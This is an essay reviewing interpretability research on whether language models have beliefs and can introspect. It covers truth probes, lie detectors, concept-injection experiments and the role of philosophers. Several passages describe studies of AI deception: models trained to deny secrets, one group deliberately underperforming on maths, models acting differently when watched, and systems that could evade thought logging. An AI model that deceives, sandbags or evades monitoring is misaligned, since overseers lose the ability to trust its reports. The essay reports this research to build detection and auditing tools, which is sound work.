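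In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) designed their experiments on LLaMA-2 models with this criticism in mind. They wrote simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, added versions with "not", and joined statements with "and" and "or". They also checked whether probes were detecting probable text instead of true text. Negated statements help separate the two, because the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Probes trained to distinguish probable from improbable text did worse than chance at identifying true statements in some of the negated data. By contrast, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers identified true Spanish translations with over 95 per cent accuracy in the two larger models.

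Then they intervened. They found a direction for truth by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones, $\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$, added it to the activations for false statements, and asked the model to label them. Let $d$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", and let the star mark the value after the intervention. The size of the effect is

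$$\frac{d^{*}_{\text{false}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}}$$

A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and a score of 1 means that the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, used the same statements but found a direction that scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well. Probes with similar accuracy can therefore find directions that differ greatly in how much the model uses them.

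The direction that separates probable from improbable text scored 0.70, even though it is bad at telling true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it may have scored this well because the test statements were Spanish translations, for which truth and probability nearly coincide. They also concede that with such uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish true statements from "commonly believed" ones.

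*Truth is Universal*, a later paper that addresses negation, reports a classifier that sorts simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy and detects more complex lies with 95 per cent accuracy. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe the underlying account as one in which models have one direction for truth in general and another that depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negative. A probe trained only on affirmative statements could not tell the two directions apart, which would explain the earlier failures.

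### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions that an internal state found by a probe must meet before it makes sense to call it a belief. The first two are accuracy and coherence. To be accurate, the state should usually be right on matters where the model ought to know the answer, which include geography but not the merits of Keynesian economics. Like Davidson, they think interpretation has to begin by assuming that the subject is right about obvious things. To be coherent, the beliefs attributed to the model should stay the same when a statement is rephrased and should respect logic, so that the model is not said to believe both that seven is larger than two and that it is not.

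The other two criteria are uniformity and use. Uniformity means that the same method of reading beliefs should work for cities, numbers and people, since otherwise nobody could apply it to questions whose answers they don't already know. Use means that the model should rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella for someone going out in the rain. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and it recommends a newspaper instead, the state probably functioned as a belief. Accuracy and use resemble Harding's criteria of information and use, but coherence and uniformity are specific to belief. All four criteria are matters of degree.

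Marks and Tegmark's direction is fairly accurate, and there is some evidence that the model uses it. However, in some layers, statements about cities and their negations separate along different directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity and coherence. They admit that uniformity is partly a convenience for the researcher, and a model that tracked truth piecemeal would still have beliefs in some sense. So when a probe fails on uniformity, the safest conclusion is that researchers cannot yet read the model's beliefs in general, though the model may still have them.

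### A lie detector meets trained liars

Cooney and colleagues first prompted 31 models to lie about facts the models knew, and found that lie detectors generally worked better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to have a secret and deny it. One group, for example, assumed the user was a woman but claimed not to know the user's gender. Another deliberately did badly on mathematics questions asked in English.

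To check that these models held the beliefs they denied, the team looked for those beliefs in the chains of thought and then tested the models in new situations. For example, when a user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the form of the verb shows what the model assumes about the user's sex. Models built on the newer of two base models acted on the belief they denied in 78 per cent of such cases, and those built on the older one in 60 per cent. The team acknowledges that this approach is circular. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a kind of lie detection, so researchers can only build lying models for tests if they already know how to catch them in some situations.

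The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers judged honest. Guessing scores 0.50. The prompted figures are for the same base models.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive completions | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe read as the model answers "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
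| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A separate language model that read the chains of thought scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage, because the team had kept only examples whose chains revealed the belief. The first probe's score fell partly because of where the team set the threshold for calling something a lie. Without a threshold, the probe still ranked a lie above an honest answer about 75 per cent of the time. The team also found a mistake in the code behind an influential 2025 probe, which was reported to catch at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers with 1 per cent false alarms. After they corrected the code, the figure for deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2 per cent.

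By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the probes are reasonably accurate on prompted lies but fail something close to uniformity, because they do not carry over from one way of producing lies to another. The main experiments did not test whether the readings stay coherent under rephrasing. They also did not change the activations, so they provide no evidence that the model uses what the probes detect. Cooney and colleagues conclude that such detectors might help in a wider audit but cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

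### Wanting and intending

There is less evidence about models' desires than about their beliefs. On the usual view, a system desires something if it tends to do what it believes will bring that thing about, so a researcher has to know its beliefs to infer its desires. Inferring its beliefs also requires knowing its desires, because a model that aims to inform people and one that aims to deceive them will say very different things, even though both do better with accurate beliefs. This is why Herrmann and Levinstein find it harder to test whether a model uses a belief than whether it uses a representation of grammatical number.

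Whether a model could have beliefs without desires depends on the theory. Goldstein and Levinstein compare two in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024). Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour, and that it can't have one without the other. A model that had internal representations but wanted nothing might therefore not believe anything either. Representationalists look for internal states that play the right roles, so their view more easily allows belief without desire.

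Williams, whose work Friedman and Duede discuss, has looked for intentions in language models. One candidate is a state that appears when a model writes a rhyming couplet and selects the last word well before reaching it. The state seems to direct what the model writes, and it concerns something at least ten words or word-pieces ahead. But after the model has selected "hat", the alternative "cat" continues to influence the line. Williams thinks this is unlike an intention, which commits a person to one course of action and ends their deliberation. Friedman and Duede reply that sensible people keep a backup plan and often carry out their first plan in a way that leaves the backup open. Both readings fit the couplet, but an experimenter could try to distinguish them by making "hat" unusable halfway through the line and seeing whether the model switches smoothly to "cat".

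### Whether propositions are the right unit

When interpretability researchers discussed Chalmers's proposal online, some doubted that networks divide up their work by proposition. One network might store *p* and use general-purpose logic to work out "*p* or *q*" when asked, while another might store "*p* or *q*" as a separate fact. The belief "*p* or *q*" would appear in both networks' logs, although the networks may behave differently in a new situation. A description of their circuits would capture the difference. Others answered that people describe their own knowledge in propositions, so an explanation for people should use them too, even if much human thought consists of images and sensations.

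Chalmers can accept most of this. He is an explanatory pluralist too, and grants that an account of the algorithm will often predict better. An account in terms of attitudes adds the system's reasons, in a form people can follow. His suggestion to log mechanisms alongside attitudes would also distinguish the two networks, although the distinction would then depend on the circuits, as the critics wanted.

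Another difficulty goes back to Quine and Davidson. *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the possibility that several incompatible sets of attitudes fit all the evidence equally well, in which case a thought log would depend on the interpreter's choices. For example, a model that gets a sum wrong may want to help but believe the wrong answer, or it may know the right answer but want to fail, and its behaviour fits both explanations. Internal evidence can sometimes decide between them, for instance if an intervention shows that the model computed the right answer and then suppressed it. Lewis's starting point has this advantage over Davidson's, but nobody has shown that internal evidence can decide in every case.

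### Behaviour, stakes and minds

Friedman and Duede think internal methods are currently too fragile to establish whether a model believes or wants something. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A barrister may accept, for the purposes of a trial, that her client is innocent, and act on this without believing it. Acceptance guides what she does, covers many topics and has to be fairly coherent, so a state of acceptance could pass Herrmann and Levinstein's tests. But belief follows the evidence and stays the same across settings, while acceptance changes with what is at stake. To find out which a model has, researchers must vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what it does.

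Friedman and Duede would therefore start from behaviour, varying a model's prompts, tools, training and conversation history. They borrow an example from neuroscience, where researchers discovered how certain electric fish filter signals only after watching the fish hunt. Behavioural work on belief has already had some success. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) credits a model with a belief when its answers to related questions agree, and finds that larger models pass this check more often. Smolin (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers and used it to predict answers to new prompts. The predictions were good enough for highly capable models that he considers it useful to describe them as having beliefs.

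The case for behaviour is convincing, but internal evidence is still needed. Friedman and Duede themselves note that a model may act differently when it detects that someone is watching, and that is when researchers who study behaviour most need another source of evidence. Researchers can run a probe in all the settings Friedman and Duede recommend. If the probe's reading changed with the stakes while the model's evidence stayed the same, that would count against belief and in favour of acceptance.

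Chalmers allows generalised propositional attitudes, which do not require a mind. This lets him avoid the objection that a language model has no mind and therefore no beliefs. A thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70 without wanting anything in the human sense. Attitudes of this kind are often enough to predict what a system will do. But this is a much lower standard for belief and desire, and a researcher who calls a model a liar on this basis should not suggest that it has done something blameworthy.

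Chalmers does not think thought logging would guarantee safety, because a sophisticated system could find ways to evade it. Cooney and colleagues add that a model could probably have harmful goals without being aware enough of them to report them. A perfect lie detector would not flag such a model for denying those goals, so auditors also have to look for the goals directly.

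## How machine-learning researchers have received the work, and how philosophers join it

If models could report their internal states reliably, the easiest way to find out what a model believes or wants would be to ask it. Since about 2023, philosophers and machine-learning researchers have studied whether models can do this, sometimes as co-authors. Williams and colleagues use this exchange between the two fields as a case study to argue that interpretability needs philosophy.

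### Can a model report its own states?

Early studies of self-knowledge in language models measured only whether a model's statements about itself were accurate. In 2023 the philosopher Robert Long pointed out that accurate statements do not show that a model has direct access to its own internal states. Its training text contains a lot about language models, so it could correctly infer from that text that it is bad at multiplying large numbers. Long wanted experiments that distinguish direct access from this kind of inference, and he then joined a team that ran one.

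Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, reasoned that if a model has direct access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even when the other model has been trained on that behaviour. They asked, for example, what the second character of a model's output would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". They trained Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 facts about its own behaviour, trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, did so for Llama 31.8 per cent of the time, and more examples did not close the gap. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o.

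The advantage was limited to short answers. Models could not predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?". Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald objected in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) that the effect needed special training and that the comparison did not control for how similar the two models were. Models predict similar models better, so a model may have an advantage in predicting itself simply because it is the closest match. Binder and colleagues themselves suspect that the model works out what it would say and then reads off the second letter, which requires no awareness of its own states.

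Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore prefers to call this self-modelling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) compares several definitions of introspection, including one by the philosophers François Kammerer and Keith Frankish, and sets four conditions of its own. The model's description of its state must be accurate, and it must depend causally on that state. The state's influence on the description must not pass through text the model has already written. The model must also in some way represent that it is in the state. A model pushed towards the word "love" would fail this last condition if it said "I am thinking about love" merely because "love" was the most likely next word.

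To test for this, Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a word such as "bread", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation. He had told the model that researchers might inject a thought, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, and named the concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. Without an injection, Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials. Lindsey concedes that he has only indirect evidence for the last of his four conditions.

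### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Harvey Lederman, a philosopher, and Kyle Mahowald, a linguist, noticed that this measure of success combines two abilities. A model might detect that something has changed without access to what was injected. It could still sometimes name the right concept, because adding "bread" to a model's activations makes it more likely to talk about bread.

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of its usable answers but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. For Llama, the maximums were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. Of the 4,733 times Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. If the model had partial access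 to the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

Other manipulations also affected detection and naming differently. Putting the concept word into the model's side of the conversation beforehand raised correct naming more than detection at every layer. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed, but at later layers the model mentioned the concept much less often. Wrong guesses also came earlier than right ones, about 12 words into the answer compared with an average of 15 to 43, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to a 1977 account by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, on which people often invent explanations of their behaviour after the fact.

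The evidence that Qwen detects injections is weaker than these figures suggest. At many layers, it was just as likely to report an injection in *another* model. Even at one of the better layers, it agreed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection more often than it agreed with either claim, so Lederman and Mahowald still conclude that there is some introspection. They did not test Claude, so their results cast doubt on whether Lindsey's model had access to the content but do not settle the question.

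Interpretability researchers quickly took up Lederman and Mahowald's distinction. Macar, Lindsey and colleagues (*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 2026) traced detection in the open model Gemma3-27B to internal features that respond to many different injections and suppress features that produce a default "no". Naming the concept depended on largely separate mechanisms in later layers. This is good support for the distinction from a different kind of evidence, and Lindsey's co-authorship suggests that he took it seriously.

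### What counts as noticing

It is still unclear what a model detects when it detects an injection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's experiment "someone changed my activations" and "something is odd" were true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, but did not directly change its activations. Two models that had passed Lindsey's version often reported an injected thought in these trials too. When the models could choose between a manipulated prompt, an injection and neither, they did not reliably tell the two manipulations apart.

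Singh and colleagues are language-model researchers, but they frame the problem with philosophers' accounts of introspection, and they thank Chalmers for comments. The accounts they have in mind are demanding and require a state that is *about* another internal state. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold could be accurate without having such a state. Singh and colleagues accept that even a model that passed their harder test might work like that program.

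Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, disagree about the standard. They injected a concept at one of ten marked positions, or nowhere, and asked the model which position had changed. Three small models identified the right position between 44 and 66 per cent of the time, averaged over several ways of labelling the positions, compared with 10 per cent for guessing among the ten. One group of attention heads influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two heads in a later layer influenced which position it named. Writing the concept word at a position did not have the same effect, which is some evidence against a general sensitivity to odd text, although one odd word is much milder than an instruction to be obsessed. Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is introspective access, provided that the report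 depends on the internal change and is not just a direct translation of it into words.

More experiments of this kind will not resolve that disagreement, because it is partly about what the word should mean. For safety, the practical question is whether a model that passes can also report its goals or the reasons for its answers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that it can. In a similar task with nine sentences, a simple probe found the altered sentence 98.3 per cent of the time early in a model's training, when the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly 89.6 per cent of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2 per cent, well above chance. The location of a change is apparently very easy to recover, so a model may need far less access to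 its own internal states to report it than to report a goal.

### Philosophers as co-authors

Harding's criteria concern single representations. To claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers need to test several internal states together, and the most developed test is *causal abstraction*. Suppose the proposed algorithm adds three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Its intermediate sum is 3 for the input 1, 2, 3 and 9 for the input 4, 5, 6. If the 9 replaces the 3 in the first calculation, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12. Researchers then copy the activations thought to hold the intermediate sum from the network's run on the second input into its run on the first, and check whether the network also answers 12. The more such swaps give matching answers, the better the algorithm describes the network.

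In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use this idea to answer an old question in the philosophy of computing about what makes it true that a physical system carries out one computation and not another. They argue that it is best pursued alongside questions about how a system generalises and what an account of it predicts. That is a sensible response to Méloux and colleagues' finding that rival algorithms can match the same tiny network perfectly.

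Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) address another old dispute in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Since the 1980s, critics of neural networks have argued that thought requires symbols that can take on different values, as $x$ does in algebra, and that networks lack a mechanism for this. Wu, Geiger and Millière trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on short programs. A program might set $a$ to 3, $b$ to $a$ and $c$ to $b$, and the network had to give the value of $c$. These chains of assignments were up to four steps long, and each program also contained irrelevant chains.

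The network went through three phases. It first guessed numbers at random, then relied on a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program, and finally learned to follow the chains with a method that built on the shortcut instead of replacing it. Accuracy alone would not have shown how the network did this. Interventions showed that it used the activations at each position as a kind of addressable memory, with attention heads moving values between positions. The philosophical dispute shaped the task, because a program with distracting chains separates systematic binding from a rule of thumb that happens to work. The result shows that a network can learn to bind variables without built-in machinery, but not that large language models do so in ordinary text.

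### How much influence philosophers have

Williams and colleagues describe engagement with philosophy among interpretability researchers as "a minority trend". They are arguing for a larger role for philosophers, so they have a motive both to find examples of success and to call the current role too small. Technical researchers' own work is more useful evidence. Marks and Tegmark designed their truth datasets partly in response to Levinstein and Herrmann, and Singh and colleagues built an experiment around philosophers' definitions. Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge in their 2025 survey of the field's open problems, from which Williams and colleagues take their three examples, that some of the questions are philosophical. Together, these cases show that philosophers have influenced research on a few topics, mostly ones they had already written about extensively, such as belief and introspection.

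Williams and colleagues answer several objections, including the objection that interpretability researchers can do the philosophy themselves. They reply that doing philosophy well takes training, and that philosophers, who do not have to build the systems, are often better placed to question the assumptions behind a project.

The objection is stronger than this reply suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets out rules, drawn mostly from neuroscience, for moving from an experiment to a claim about a mechanism. One rule, much like Harding's distinction, separates information that is present in a network from information the network uses. Another separates whether a component matters from what it does. In zebra finches, for example, temporarily silencing one brain region stops the birds singing at once, but permanently destroying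 it disrupts their song only for a while. These disruptions apparently come from disturbing other circuits, so they are a poor guide to the region's function. Researchers can clearly reach such principles without philosophers, but philosophers can help them find distinctions sooner and have more practice at noticing when two sides are using a word differently.

Another objection is that philosophy has no record of helping. The introspection work is a fair answer, because the distinction between detecting and identifying an injected thought led to new measurements and matched what researchers later found inside a model. But Lederman's contribution came in a joint paper with a linguist that included many experiments, and psychologists' work on human self-knowledge was just as important to Singh and colleagues. Philosophy has also so far helped to produce better experiments, but nobody has yet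 shown that it has made a deployed model safer.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Demand for foundational work depends on what interpretability is for. In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as fully as possible. It would instead pursue "pragmatic" interpretability, choosing problems that matter for safety and judging methods by measurable progress on them. That month, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal of fully understanding networks.

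A pragmatic researcher who only wants to catch lies may not care whether a probe detects beliefs, but still needs some idea of what it detects to predict where it will fail. Some lie detectors worked well on models prompted to lie but failed on models trained to lie. Pragmatic teams are therefore likely to want definitions and controls, and to have little patience for a general theory of explanation.

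The ambitious project needs such a theory, and some technical researchers have started writing one. Kola Ayonrinde, of the UK AI Security Institute, and Louis Jaburi came to philosophy from machine learning. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), they hold that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. On their account, an explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so matching the outputs is not enough. They use Harding's criteria for what counts as a representation. They also argue that the project can succeed only if people can understand the algorithms that networks learn. They call the conjecture that people can understand them the Principle of Explanatory Optimism.

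This claim could be false, so it is useful to have it stated openly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each network has a unique underlying explanation. That conflicts with the pluralism of Williams and colleagues and is hard to reconcile with Méloux and colleagues' result.

Philosophers also have competition for this work. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect a mathematical theory of training to relate to interpretability roughly as physics relates to biology, and they hope it will give safety research firmer foundations. Such a theory might explain why networks develop the internal structures they do, but it would not by itself determine which of those structures are beliefs.

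### Getting started in late 2026

A philosopher joining this work needs enough linear algebra to understand directions and projections, enough statistics to design a control, and enough Python to run an open model and change its activations. Standard software makes changing activations fairly easy, since a short function can add a vector at a chosen layer. Coding assistants make the work easier still, and Lederman and Mahowald report using one to run and analyse their experiments. They used two of the largest open models available, but a beginner does not need models that large, since the smallest of Zou and colleagues' models has only four billion parameters.

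Replicating an experiment is a sensible first project for a philosopher. Lederman and Mahowald began with Neev Parikh's public code for repeating Lindsey's experiment, then added concepts and controls. A more philosophical project would turn a disputed criterion into a test. For example, one could add Singh and colleagues' "obsession" prompts to Zou and colleagues' location task and see whether the heads that control reporting respond to strange instructions as they do to injections. If they did, the case for a general sensitivity to oddness would be stronger. For a larger project, it is probably best to write a joint paper with a technical researcher, who will notice when an experiment does not measure what the philosopher's argument depends on.

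Both fields have venues for this work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) hosted a philosophy workshop, PhilML, in 2026, and a separate PhilML conference meets in Munich. Some machine-learning conferences accept position papers, which suit a conceptual argument. Buckner has run a workshop on AI metacognition at the University of Florida, where Lederman and Mahowald discussed their results. Philosophy journals have also published this work, including Harding's criteria in *The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* and Herrmann and Levinstein's in *Minds and Machines*.

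Permanent posts in this specific subject are harder to document. Iwan Williams works at the University of Copenhagen's Center for Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence, and the Carlsberg Foundation funded his paper with colleagues. Lederman has a post in a philosophy department, and Coefficient Giving supported his work with Mahowald through an initiative at the University of Texas at Austin. Long works at Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies the welfare of AI systems. The Anthropic Fellows Program, which supported some of the research on introspection mechanisms, is an option for people who already have the technical skills. Williams and colleagues recommend that interpretability labs take on philosophers-in-residence and that universities supervise students jointly across departments, but these are proposals, and a newcomer can't count on finding such a position.
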